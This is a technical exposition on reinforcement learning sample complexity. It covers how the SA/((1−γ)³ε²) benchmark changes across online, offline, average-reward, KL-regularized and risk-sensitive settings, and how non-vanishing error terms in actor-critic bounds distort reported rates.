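A calculation for one hard MDP gives an idea of how many samples are actually needed. The MDP has the layout of Zurek and Chen's hard MDPs, with 99 working states, but in each of these states nine of the ten actions keep the machine working with probability 0.900 and the best one does so with probability 0.904. Always taking a wrong action in one of these states lowers the value by slightly more than 0.1. The plug-in method makes this mistake if a worse action happens to keep the machine working more often in the samples than the best one. By the normal approximation,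 about 165,000 samples per state-action pair keep the probability of making this mistake in any of the 99 states below 5 per cent.

The total is 165 million samples, roughly 10,000 times fewer than the upper bound and 15,000 times more than the lower bound. The target still requires many samples because an error of 0.1 is only 1 per cent of the largest possible value.

The constants also affect the burn-in. In theory, the 2026 theorem applies from about 1/(1−γ) samples per pair, which is ten at γ = 0.9. But with its actual constant, its bound on the loss in this example stays above 10, the largest possible loss, until n reaches about 174,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing with fewer samples. Yet on the hard MDP described above, 165,000 samples per pair are already enough to find a policy within 0.1 of the best.

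## How the benchmark changes with the data, the error measure and the problem

The rate SA/((1−γ)³ε²) describes how many simulator calls it takes to find a policy whose expected discounted reward is within ε of the best possible from every state. Published rates that look much better or much worse usually apply to a different setting. A faster rate does not contradict the lower bound if some condition used to prove the bound no longer holds. Rates can be slower when the learner has less control over its data or when the objective is harder to estimate.

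### Learning from one continuous run

Without a simulator, a learner has to act in the environment it is learning about, so one can judge it by how often it acts badly, without requiring it to stop and output a policy. In *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, Lattimore and Hutter use the sample complexity of exploration, the number of time steps at which the learner's policy is more than ε worse than the best policy from its current state.

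Their algorithm acts as if the most favourable MDP consistent with its data were the true one. They prove that it makes at most about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) such bad steps, up to logarithms, if each state-action pair has at most two possible next states and the algorithm knows which two. Without that assumption, their bound is larger by a factor of S. Their lower bound has the same order as the first upper bound and applies to every learner, including one whose actions depend on the whole history.

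The third factor of 1/(1−γ) in this lower bound comes from steps spent waiting, unlike the third factor in the simulator bounds. In the hard MDP, the learner repeatedly reaches a decision state, where one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state. This is a bandit problem, and the learner chooses wrongly on the order of A/((1−γ)²ε²) times. Before each decision, it spends about 1/(1−γ) steps in a waiting state where its actions have no effect. If it will choose wrongly afterwards, its policy is already suboptimal while it waits, so the waiting steps count too. With a simulator, a learner that knew the rest of this MDP could skip the waiting state and would need only about A/((1−γ)²ε²) samples.

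A learner can take few bad steps without finding a good policy. Suppose its first action leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. Every policy is optimal there, so no later step counts as bad, and the learner never finds out what it should have done. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2020) describes this as a fundamental limitation of online learning without restarts.

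It also affects their own measure, regret, which adds up the learner's losses V*(s_t) − V^π(s_t) over T steps. They prove upper and lower bounds on regret of order √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5, again up to logarithms. Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives SA/((1−γ)³ε²) steps for an average loss of ε, the same expression as with a simulator. But the upper bound takes this form only once T exceeds about S³A²/(1−γ)⁴. For 100 states, ten actions and γ = 0.9, that is a trillion steps, and the average loss by then is about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 10.

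### Data that rarely reach a state

Suppose the operator's machine also overheats about once every 1,000 steps, and the operator must then choose between two cooling procedures with slightly different chances of success. If telling them apart takes 500 trials of each, a simulator can supply the data in 1,000 calls. One continuous run takes about a million steps, because the machine is working normally in nearly all of them.

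If the least frequent state-action pair makes up a share μ of the steps, collecting n samples of it takes about n/μ steps. With n of order 1/((1−γ)³ε²), the total is of order 1/(μ(1−γ)³ε²), ignoring the dependence between successive steps. The coverage factor 1/μ replaces SA, and the two are equal only when all pairs are equally common.

An offline learner cannot collect more data. If the record contains no instance of overheating, no method can learn from it which procedure is better. Chen and colleagues describe this as a problem of limited coverage and a mismatch between the data and the policy to be learned. A common measure of the mismatch is the single-policy coverage factor C*. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often an optimal policy visits the pair to how often the pair appears in the data. If the previous operator was so cautious that the machine overheated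 only one-fiftieth as often as it would under the optimal policy, C* is at least 50. Data from an optimal operator have C* = 1, even if they contain no examples of bad decisions.

The simulator lower bound still holds for a single run, because a learner with a simulator could imitate the run. The upper bound, however, assumes that the learner can sample every state-action pair equally often, and this assumption fails for a single run. Expert data can make learning easier than the benchmark suggests, because the expert's choices already indicate which actions are good and the learner may not need to compare all A of them. The lower-bound proofs exclude such hints. In Zurek and Chen's proof, for example, the number of samples from each pair does not depend on which action is planted.

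### Which error has to be small

The overheating example also shows why the starting state matters. Suppose using the wrong cooling procedure lowers the value of the overheated state by 2. At γ = 0.9, the same mistake lowers the value of the working state by only about 0.02, because the machine will probably not overheat until far in the future. A policy that always makes this mistake is 0.1-optimal from the working state but not from every state.

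A guarantee for every state implies the same guarantee for any average over start states. But if the average loss over 100 equally likely start states is at most ε, the loss from a single state can still be 100ε. Using an average guarantee to ensure a loss of at most ε from every state would require reducing the average to ε/100, which takes 10,000 times as many samples when the number of samples scales as 1/ε².

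Zurek and Chen's lower-bound proof also fails when the loss is averaged over start states, because their MDPs have one planted action in one state, and missing it causes no loss from the other states. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, obtains the same rate under this averaged loss by making many decisions uncertain at once. The lower bound is of order K/((1−γ)³ε²) for K state-action pairs. Liu's objective includes a penalty on the policy, but this form of the bound applies when the penalty is too weak to matter.

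Many algorithms produce a sequence of policies, and a guarantee may cover the loss of the best policy, the average loss or only the loss of the last policy. If an algorithm alternates between running the machine slowly and running it fast, the best policy loses nothing, the average loss is 0.55, and the last policy may lose 1.10. A bound on the average loss also covers the expected loss of a policy picked at random from the sequence. A bound on the best policy's loss only guarantees that the sequence contains a good policy. With a simulator, the learner can find that policy by evaluating all of them on one fresh set of samples, which takes about as many samples as the benchmark, with an additional logarithm of the number of policies. Without a simulator, the learner may be unable to find it.

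The largest difference is between a small loss and a small gradient. Methods that adjust the parameters θ of a policy usually climb the gradient of its value J(θ), and they often guarantee only that the gradient becomes small. *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Koppel and Ribeiro, 2019) proves rates from ε⁻² to ε⁻⁴ for methods that alternate between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. These rates are for reaching a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Such a point need not be optimal, because J is generally not concave in θ.

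A gradient can be small at a very bad policy. Suppose a problem has one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, and the policy chooses the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At γ = 0.9, the policy's value is 10p and its derivative with respect to θ is 10p(1−p). The derivative is about 0.01 at both p = 0.999 and p = 0.001, but the first policy's value is only 0.01 below the optimum, while the second's is 9.99 below. An algorithm that starts at the second policy meets a gradient tolerance of 0.01 without any data. This does not contradict the lower bound, which concerns the loss in value.

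Rates for gradients also depend on whether ε limits the norm or its square. Suppose C/x² samples guarantee that

‖∇J(θ)‖² ≤ x.

To guarantee ‖∇J(θ)‖ ≤ ε instead, set x = ε². The number of samples becomes

C/(ε²)² = C/ε⁴.

"ε⁻² for the squared gradient norm" and "ε⁻⁴ for the gradient norm" are the same result. For ε = 0.1, the first convention gives 100C samples and the second 10,000C, so the exponent means little without the convention. For some classes of policies, the loss is at most a constant times the gradient norm, so the rate for the loss is also ε⁻⁴.

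### Average reward and unknown horizons

The discounted bound goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, but finitely many samples can still be enough to find a near-optimal policy for the long-run average reward per step. The two-state machine earns an average of 0.8 per step if it always runs slowly and two-thirds if it always runs fast, because each fast cycle averages two working steps and one repair step.

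The quantity that replaces the effective horizon is the span of the optimal bias function. The bias of a state measures how much total reward an optimal policy gains or loses by starting there, and the span is the difference between the best and the worst state. For the machine it is 0.8, the reward lost during one repair. Let H be an upper bound on this span (not the effective horizon). Zurek and Chen prove that order

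SAH log(SA/δ)/ε²

samples are enough for an average reward within ε of the best. This assumes that some policy can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

Zurek and Chen's method still uses a discount factor, chosen according to the number of samples. An error of ε per step corresponds to an error of ε/(1−γ) in discounted value, which turns the discounted benchmark into SA/((1−γ)ε²). Discounting distorts the average reward by about (1−γ)H, where H is roughly the most that values differ between states. So 1−γ has to be about ε/H, which gives SAH/ε³. Zurek and Chen remove the extra 1/ε by using the fact that values differ by only about H, instead of 1/(1−γ). This replaces one of the discounted bound's three factors of 1/(1−γ) with H, and converting the error cancels the other two. A bound containing log(1/(1−γ)) would also have added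 a logarithm of the sample size, because the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) has to grow with the number of samples.

Choosing the discount factor requires knowing H. Solving the estimated MDP directly for average reward avoids this, but the bound then contains the diameter D instead of H. The diameter is the longest expected time to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair of states. It is 2 for the machine, since the quickest way to break it is to run it fast. The span is never larger than the diameter. For oblivious sampling, Zurek and Chen prove a matching lower bound using MDPs whose span and diameter are both of order D.

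This is consistent with the discounted lower bound. In Zurek and Chen's discounted MDPs, every machine eventually breaks permanently, so every policy has a long-run average reward of zero and no samples are needed to find an optimal one under that criterion.

The horizon can also depend on the policy, as when the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest total cost. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (Tarbouriech, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) proves an upper bound that grows like B³/(cε²), where every step costs at least c and B is the largest optimal cost from any state. An optimal policy takes at most B/c steps on average to reach the goal, so B/c plays a role similar to that of 1/(1−γ) in discounted problems. If some steps are free, c is zero and the bound is infinite. The paper handles this case by adding an artificial cost proportional to ε to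 the free steps, which changes the rate to ε⁻³. The guarantee then compares the result only with policies that reach the goal reasonably quickly. Whether the slower rate is necessary remains open.

### Competing with a limited set of policies

Li studies agnostic policy learning, in which the learner receives a class of policies and must perform nearly as well as the best of them. The class need not contain an optimal policy, and all of its policies may be poor.

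If the class contains only two policies, the learner can run each one many times from the start and compare the average rewards. For a fixed number of steps per run, this takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, regardless of the number of states. Li's general result for simulators replaces SA with the spanning capacity of the class, which is roughly the largest number of different state-action pairs that its policies can reach at the same step, across all deterministic environments. The spanning capacity is at most 2 for two policies, but it can grow exponentially with the number of steps for a rich class.

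The discounted lower bound compares the learner with the best of all policies, so it does not apply here. Missing a planted action adds no error if no policy in the class takes it either. Li also finds that a small spanning capacity is not sufficient in online learning, where the learner can't return to a state of its choice. Good coverage does not always help either. Even with a simulator, some environments have a single data distribution that would cover all the policies well, yet every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the spanning capacity.

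### Problems with a clear best action

If the best action in each state has a Q* value at least Δ above the runner-up's, and Δ is known, the learner can stop once every estimate of Q* has an error below Δ/2. The action with the highest estimate in each state is then optimal. This takes about SA/((1−γ)³Δ²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, and the resulting policy is ε-optimal for every ε > 0.

Adaptive methods can use the individual gaps. *Beyond No Regret* (2021) cites the Bespoke algorithm, whose sample complexity, ignoring its dependence on the horizon, is the sum over all state-action pairs of log(1/δ)/max{ε², Δ(s, a)²}. In the two-state machine, the gap is 0.16 when the machine works and 0.72 when it is broken. If each best action's gap is defined as the difference between its value and the second-best action's, the sum at ε = 0.01 is about 82 without the logarithm, while using 1/ε²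 for all four pairs gives 40,000. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (Al Marjani and Proutiere, 2020) also accounts for how much the value of the next state varies, since a small gap is easy to detect when there is little noise.

The same effect appears in linear MDPs, where the learner describes state-action pairs by d features. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (Taupin, Jedra and Proutière, 2022) gives an upper bound of order d(log(1/δ) + d)/(ε + Δ)², where Δ is the smallest gap. Once ε is well below Δ, reducing ε further barely increases the bound.

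The 1/ε² in the minimax lower bound comes from problems whose gaps shrink with ε. In Zurek and Chen's MDPs, taking the planted action once instead of the baseline action gains only on the order of (1−γ)ε. A class of problems with a fixed minimum gap excludes these MDPs once ε is small enough.

### Objectives that penalize a change of policy

A regularized objective subtracts a penalty from the reward at each step, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from a fixed reference policy. If the reference is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, or randomness. The optimal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(Q*(s, a)/β), where Q* includes future penalties.

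Errors cause smaller losses under this objective. Suppose two actions differ in value by 0.1 but the learner estimates that they are equal. Without a penalty, it may choose the worse one and lose 0.1. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, it chooses each with probability 0.5, while the best policy chooses the better one with probability 0.525, and the loss is about 0.00125. In general, missing a difference d that is small compared with β causes a loss of about d²/(8β).

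This changes the lower-bound calculation. For a mistake to cost ε, the difference in value has to be of order √(βε) instead of ε. Detecting a difference d takes about 1/((1−γ)³d²) samples per pair, which now comes to 1/((1−γ)³βε). When ε is larger than β, the loss is again roughly proportional to d and the usual rate returns. For K state-action pairs, Liu proves upper and lower bounds of order

K/((1−γ)³ε max{ε, β}),

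up to logarithms, for ε below the order of both 1/(1−γ) and 1/((1−γ)²β). The table shows this expression for 1,000 pairs and γ = 0.9.

| Penalty weight β | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 1 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million |

The plug-in method attains this rate. A simple proof that squares the error in Q*, divides by β and sums over the effective horizon would give a fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Liu avoids the extra factor because a Bellman equation links the errors in successive states, which limits how much the errors can vary across actions over a whole trajectory. In simulations of a two-action problem with effective horizons between 20 and 320, the loss at β = 1, multiplied by the number of samples, grew like the horizon to the power 3.02.

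The faster rate applies only when the goal is the regularized optimum. With ten actions, a uniform reference and γ = 0.9, that optimum can be up to 23β worse than the best policy without the penalty. Getting within 0.1 of the best unpenalized policy would require β below about 0.004, and since ε is then much larger than β, the rate is 1/ε² again. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) uses regularization in this way, as a computational tool for the ordinary objective. A very strong penalty makes data unnecessary, because the reference policy is then worse than the regularized optimum by at most 1/(8β(1−γ)³), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and β = 1,250.

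Developers often use such a penalty when they train a language model on human feedback, to keep it close to the starting model. In the simplest version, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and there is no later step. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound of order log N × min{1/(βε), 1/ε²} for this problem, where N measures the number of distinguishable reward functions.

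The upper bound is of order log N × max{D²/β², 1/(βε)}. The coverage factor D² is the ratio of the largest squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on any prompt and response to their average squared disagreement on responses from the reference model. It is large if the reference model rarely produces the responses needed to tell which function is right. With β = 0.1, D² = 100 and ε = 0.001, both terms in the maximum are 10,000. If coverage multiplied the rate, as it does in many earlier bounds, the result would be a million. The algorithm avoids this by sampling from the reference model only for a first batch of data, and then sampling from an improved policy.

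Later work extends the fast rates to online learning. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that regret can grow like log T in both MDPs and single-step problems, so the average loss is about log(T)/T and falls to ε after roughly 1/ε steps. For K arms, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives an upper bound of order K log²(T)/β and a lower bound of order K log(T)/β. When the penalty is weak, the regret is of order √(KT log T), which corresponds to the usual 1/ε². For offline data, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a rate of 1/ε if the data cover one good policy. In problems with many steps, though, the best offline bound Liu lists is proportional to C*/(βε) and contains the seventh power of the horizon.

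All these rates are for the loss in the objective, reward minus penalty, so they don't imply that a language model's reward alone gets within ε of its maximum after 1/ε samples.

### When rare outcomes dominate

Entropic risk replaces the expected value of the next state with

−(1/b) log E[exp(−bV(s′))],

where a positive b penalizes uncertainty and a negative b rewards it. Suppose the next state is worth 10, except that with a probability of one in 22,000 it is worth 0. The expected value is 9.9995, but at b = 1 the expression gives only about 9.31. A learner has to draw on the order of 22,000 samples to find out whether this rare outcome exists at all. If the usual value is 100, as it can be at γ = 0.99, an outcome with a probability of about one in 10⁴³ has the same effect.

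Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, apply this measure at every step. They prove that both estimating values and finding a policy can require about SA exp(|b|/(1−γ))/(b²ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Their upper bounds have twice the exponent and extra factors of the horizon, so at γ = 0.9 and b = 1 they exceed the lower bounds by a factor of more than 22,000. The dependence on ε is still 1/ε². The benchmark's upper bound fails here because its proof uses the total-variance argument to split the variance of the return into steps, which relies on the return being a plain sum of rewards. With a plain sum, an outcome of probability p can change the expected value of the next state by at most p/(1−γ).

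The regularized objective also contains a logarithm of an average of exponentials, but it doesn't require exponentially many samples, because the average is over actions, whose reference probabilities the learner knows exactly. Entropic risk averages over next states, whose probabilities the learner has to estimate from samples.

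## Error terms that more samples do not remove

In almost all the guarantees discussed so far, the error goes to zero as the number of samples grows. Guarantees for methods that have to cope with very many states, or with data from another policy, often take a different form:

error ≤ f(T) + E0,

where f(T) shrinks towards zero as the number of samples T grows and E0 stays the same. If f(T) = 1/T and E0 = 0.2, a million samples guarantee an error of 0.200001, and no number of samples guarantees 0.1.

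Since this is an upper bound, the actual error may be much smaller than E0, or even vanish. A positive E0 limits what the bound can guarantee, but it does not imply that the algorithm stops improving.

### Tables and limited families of functions

A table with one entry per state-action pair can represent any action-value function. The table for the operator's machine needs four entries, and with enough data all four can come arbitrarily close to their true values, so E0 = 0 is possible.

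Large problems have too many state-action pairs for a table, so function approximation uses a limited family of functions instead. In the linear version, each pair has d features, and its estimated value is a weighted sum of them, with the same d weights for every pair. If d is smaller than SA, most functions lie outside the family. More data help the learner find the best function in the family but do not enlarge the family. E0 is zero only if the family contains every function the algorithm must represent.

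### Errors fixed by the representation

Suppose the critic in an actor-critic method stores one number per state and ignores the action. The actor starts by choosing both actions equally often. At γ = 0.9, repairing in the broken state is then worth 5.75 and waiting 4.70, so any single number for that state is off by at least 0.52 for one of them. Because the critic gives both actions the same value, the actor never changes its policy. It loses 8 − 6.39 = 1.61 from the working state however long it trains.

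*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri, 2021) defines ξ as the largest error, over all policies in the class, in the values that the critic would reach with unlimited data. This error is zero in the tabular case. It adds 4ξ/(1−γ)² to the paper's bound on the loss, or 400ξ at γ = 0.9. The factor of 1/(1−γ)² is probably unavoidable in general, because the paper cites an example in which a closely related method loses 2γξ/(1−γ)².

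The policy class can also be too small. Suppose two types of job arrive equally often, each type needs a different tool, and only the right tool earns a reward, which is 1. If every policy in the class must pick the first tool with the same probability for both types, every policy earns 0.5 per step on average, and at γ = 0.9 its total discounted reward is 5 less than the optimal policy's.

In their work on policy gradient methods, Agarwal, Kakade, Lee and Mahajan measure such limits with the transfer error, often written ε_bias. The advantage of an action is its value minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state. Natural policy gradient, a common rule for the actor, in effect fits the advantages with a weighted sum of the derivatives of log π(a | s) with respect to the policy's parameters. In the example, a policy that picks tools at random gives the first tool an advantage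 of 0.5 on one type of job and −0.5 on the other. The derivatives are the same for both types, so the best fit is zero, which is off by 0.5 everywhere.

The word "transfer" refers to the mismatch between the states the current policy visits, where the learner fits the advantages, and the states an optimal policy visits, where the error matters. If the current policy meets almost only the first type of job, the fit looks accurate and favours the first tool. But it is wrong on every job of the second type, which an optimal policy might meet much more often.

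*On the Global Convergence of Natural Actor-Critic with Two-layer Neural Network Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption, but states it for action values instead of advantages. Taken literally, this makes ε_bias at least as large as the largest possible value. The derivatives average to zero under the policy, so no weighted sum of them can fit a constant function. The paper's algorithm fits advantages, so the assumption should presumably be stated for advantages too.

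The inherent Bellman error also matters for methods that repeatedly apply a Bellman update and then pick the closest function in the family. It is the largest distance between the update of any function in the family and the family itself. This can be positive even if the family contains Q*. One example is the family of all multiples wQ* of the machine's optimal values, with w between 0 and 1. One update from w = 0 gives the immediate rewards 0.8, 1, 0 and 0. The closest multiple is about 0.066Q*, which differs from these rewards by up to 0.48. A bound based on the inherent Bellman error would therefore keep a positive E0. But the method still converges to Q* here, because each pass reduces the remaining gap 1 − w by 6.6 per cent.

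### Errors from the algorithm's settings

Even with a table, E0 may not be zero, because the algorithm can add lasting errors of its own. Suppose the operator estimates how often a fast run causes a breakdown by moving the estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new outcome, 1 for a breakdown and 0 otherwise. With a constant step size α = 0.1, the estimate's standard deviation stays at about 0.11 however many runs the operator observes, because each new outcome always moves the estimate by the same fraction. With α = 0.001 the standard deviation falls to 0.011, but the influence of the starting value takes about a hundred times as long to fade.

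Importance weights cause a different error. A learner uses them to evaluate a policy π with data from another policy, the behaviour policy π_b, such as a previous operator's. The learner multiplies the estimated value of each observed next action by π(a | s)/π_b(a | s), so that actions π would take more often than π_b does count for more. If π always takes an action that π_b takes 1 per cent of the time, the weight is 100 and the estimates are very noisy. Many algorithms therefore truncate the weights at a level ρ̄.

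Suppose the previous operator chose actions at random and the learner evaluates "run slowly, repair when broken". Every action this policy takes has weight 2. Truncating the weights at 1.8 removes a tenth of the future value at every step, so the discount factor is in effect 0.81 instead of 0.9. The estimated value of running slowly converges to 0.8/(1 − 0.81) = 4.21 instead of 8. In this case the learner still chooses to run slowly, because the estimate for running fast is 4.09.

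Regularisation can also leave an error. A penalty on the policy moves the optimum, as in the previous section. In *Improving Sample Complexity Bounds for (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Xu, Wang and Liang (2020) instead regularise the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities. Natural policy gradient divides the gradient by this matrix, which can be nearly singular, so they add a constant λ to its diagonal. For the one-state policy from the previous section that takes the better action with probability 0.001, λ = 0.1 shortens the update from 10 to about 0.1. Their bound contains a term proportional to λ that remains however many samples the learner draws.

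Finally, a policy that keeps some randomness can't match a deterministic optimum. If the operator follows the best policy but picks an action at random on one step in ten, the loss from the working state is 0.09. In *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Chen and Maguluri (2022) bound this type of error by 2γ/(β(1−γ)²), where a larger β makes the policy more nearly greedy. At γ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.1 when β = 1,800.

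The table separates errors that the representation fixes from errors that the user can tune away.

| Source of the error | Kind | What removes it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic cannot represent the values | Fixed | A richer family of functions | More parameters to estimate |
| Policy class cannot represent the improvement | Fixed | A richer policy class | More parameters to estimate |
| Bellman updates leave the family | Fixed | A family closed under these updates | Usually more parameters |
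| Constant step size | Tunable | A smaller step size | Slower learning |
| Truncated importance weights | Tunable | A higher truncation level | Noisier estimates |
| Regularisation | Tunable | A smaller weight | More or larger updates |
| Randomness in the policy | Tunable | A more nearly greedy policy | Larger importance weights |

Chen and Maguluri's bound on the critic's error contains both kinds of term. The approximation term vanishes when the critic uses a table, but the term from modified importance weights can remain even then.

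Part of ξ can sometimes be reduced by changing the algorithm. The critic of Chen, Khodadadian and Maguluri looks n steps ahead in each update, and a larger n brings its limit closer to the best approximation in the family. This can reduce ξ, but not below the distance between the true values and the family. Their sample bound, however, can grow exponentially with n. If the behaviour policy picks each of two actions half the time and γ = 0.9, raising n from 10 to 20 multiplies the bound by about 250,000, other things being equal.

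### Tuning comes before the exponent

A tunable error adds to the number of samples needed, because the setting that removes it has to change with ε. Suppose a bound has the form

error ≤ 1/(h²T) + h,

where the user chooses h. With h fixed at 0.1, the first term falls to 0.01 after 10,000 samples, and it needs samples in proportion to 1/ε. But the total error is then 0.11. To bring the total down to 0.01, the user can set h to 0.005, which takes 8 million samples. In general, h has to be of order ε, and T grows like 1/ε³.

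The average-reward bound in the previous section also required such tuning, because its discount factor had to approach 1 as ε shrank.

The regularisation weight λ in Xu and colleagues' theorem has a much larger effect. In the detailed version of the theorem, the number of policy updates is of order 1/(ελ²), and each update takes at least order 1/(ελ⁴) samples. With λ fixed, the total can be of order 1/ε², the rate given in the appendix (the main text has 1/ε³). Reducing the λ error term below ε requires λ of order ε. The learner then needs order 1/ε³ updates with at least order 1/ε⁵ samples each, or at least order 1/ε⁸ samples in total.

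If the critic also has a fixed approximation error, λ can't go to zero. The bound contains both λ and √ζ/λ, where ζ is the critic's mean squared approximation error, so a very small λ magnifies that error. Xu and colleagues set λ = √ζ and state that the remaining error is of order √ζ. But with that choice, the term √ζ/λ in the printed bound equals 1, however small ζ is. Balancing the two terms gives λ of order ζ^(1/4) and a remaining error of the same order. Ignoring constants, that error is 0.1 for ζ = 0.0001, compared with 0.01 if it were √ζ.

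### Four error terms in one bound

Theorem 2.2 of *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Khodadadian, Chen and Maguluri, 2021) shows how tunable errors interact when there is no approximation error. The algorithm is tabular and learns from a single trajectory of a fixed behaviour policy. In each of T rounds, the critic uses about K samples to estimate the current policy's action values. The actor then multiplies each action's probability by exp(βQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is the actor's step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The algorithm uses about TK samples in total.

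The theorem bounds the loss of the best of the T policies, measured by expected value from a given distribution of starting states. The same bound holds for a policy picked at random from the T rounds. It is the sum of four terms:

E1 = 24/(1−γ)³ × (1 − (1−γ_c)α/2)^((K−τ−n−1)/2)

E2 = 1200 √log(SA) × (ρ̄+1) F √(α(τ+n+1)) / ((1−γ)³(1−γ_c))

E3 = 4 max(0, 1 − ρ̄p) / (1−γ)⁴

E4 = log(eA) / ((1−γ)²βT)

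Here α is the critic's step size, n is the number of steps the critic looks ahead, and p is the smallest probability with which the behaviour policy takes any action. The mixing time τ is how long the run takes to reach a point where the distribution of its current state barely depends on the starting state, and it grows like log(1/α). The contraction factor γ_c is close to 1 if the run rarely visits some state-action pair. F depends on a second truncation level, which limits products of weights over several steps.

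Taking more samples per round reduces E1, the part of the critic's starting error that remains after K samples, and running more rounds reduces E4, the error from stopping the actor after T rounds. Neither affects E2, the noise from the critic's constant step size, or E3, the bias from truncation. With α and ρ̄ fixed, E2 + E3 therefore corresponds to E0.

Increasing ρ̄ to 1/p removes E3, because no weight can then exceed the truncation level. But E2 is proportional to ρ̄ + 1, so for p = 0.01, increasing ρ̄ from 1 to 100 multiplies E2 by about 50. Since E2 depends on the square root of α, offsetting this increase requires a step size about 2,550 times smaller and about 2,550 times more samples per round, ignoring logarithms.

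Setting the truncation level ρ̄ slightly below 1/p has almost no benefit. At γ = 0.9, E3 is 40,000 × (1 − ρ̄p), so truncating at 99 instead of 100 reduces E2 by only 1 per cent but adds 400 to a bound on a loss that cannot exceed 10. Lowering the second truncation level is more useful because it reduces noise without changing the values to which the critic converges.

With E3 removed, each of the other terms has to be of order ε. E4 requires T of order 1/ε. E2 requires α of order ε²/log(1/ε), and with so small a step size, E1 requires K of order log²(1/ε)/ε². Leaving α fixed gives a very different result:

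| | α fixed | α tuned to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds T | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Samples per round K | log(1/ε) | log²(1/ε)/ε² |
| Total TK | log(1/ε)/ε | log²(1/ε)/ε³ |
| Error that remains | E2 | none |

Khodadadian and colleagues report the tuned rate as 1/ε³, up to logarithms. The 1/ε rate describes only how fast E1 and E4 shrink, not how many samples are needed to reach an arbitrary accuracy. They also warn that sample complexity is not clearly defined when a constant error remains, because accepting a larger constant in exchange for a faster rate can produce almost any exponent.

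The truncation experiments used a small MDP with five states, three actions and a behaviour policy that picks actions uniformly, so ρ̄ = 3 removes the truncation bias. Over six runs per setting, the algorithm converged less well with ρ̄ = 2.5. Noise or unfinished critic estimates are a more likely cause than the bias that E3 bounds. The reward in this MDP depends only on the action, so as long as the policy is the same in every state, truncation lowers the limiting estimates of all three actions by the same amount, which does not affect the actor's update.

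### Burn-in and large constants

A bound can also be useless at realistic sample sizes without having a non-vanishing error. The table compares three invented bounds.

| Bound on the error | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/T + 0.2 (non-vanishing error) | 0.21 | 0.2001 | 0.200001 |
| 1000/T (large constant) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1/T, valid from T = 10,000 (burn-in) | no guarantee | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |

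The bound with the non-vanishing error is the smallest of the three at T = 100, but it never guarantees an error of 0.1, which the other two guarantee from 10,000 samples onwards.

The theorem of Khodadadian and colleagues has a burn-in too, since it requires K to be at least τ + n + 1. With the step size of 0.05 and n = 6 from their experiment, this minimum is only 12 samples per round. But the theorem's constants are so large that, for the same settings with ρ̄ = 3, the formula for E2 gives about 3 billion, although no policy can lose more than 10. The theorem also doesn't cover a step size this large. Reducing E2 to 0.1 requires a step size of about 7 × 10⁻²⁴, and E1 then falls to 0.1 only after about 7 × 10²⁶ samples per round.

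No one could collect that much data, but the number of samples needed is finite, so the bound can reach any given accuracy despite E2. With ρ̄ = 2.5, E3 is about 6,700, far smaller than E2 at the experiment's step size. But E3 stays at 6,700 until the user raises ρ̄, no matter how small the step size or how long the run.

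## How a constant error term lets a bound show any exponent

When a guarantee has the form "error ≤ f(T) + E0", simple algebra can make the first term shrink faster by enlarging the second, with no change to the algorithm or the data. Khodadadian and colleagues work through this algebra in an appendix and argue that the published rates in two earlier papers on actor-critic methods come from it.

### From 1/T to any power of T

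They start from the bound

error ≤ 1/T + E0,

where each of the T iterations uses one sample. If E0 = 0, an error of ε takes 1/ε samples. If E0 is positive, 1/ε samples guarantee an error of at most E0 + ε, so ε is now only the excess over a constant.

The next step uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means: the average of N non-negative numbers is at least the Nth root of their product. For two numbers, √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2. To apply it, write 1/T as the square root of a product, using any positive number a:

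1/T = √(1/(aT²) × a) ≤ 1/(2aT²) + a/2.

The shrinking term now falls like 1/T², but a constant a/2 has appeared. For general N, let one of the numbers be 1/(a^(N−1) T^N) and let the other N − 1 all equal a. Their product is 1/T^N, and its Nth root is 1/T, so

1/T ≤ 1/(N a^(N−1) T^N) + (1 − 1/N)a.

This is true for every positive a. Choosing a = E0 lets the new constant merge with the old one:

error ≤ 1/(N E0^(N−1) T^N) + (2 − 1/N)E0.

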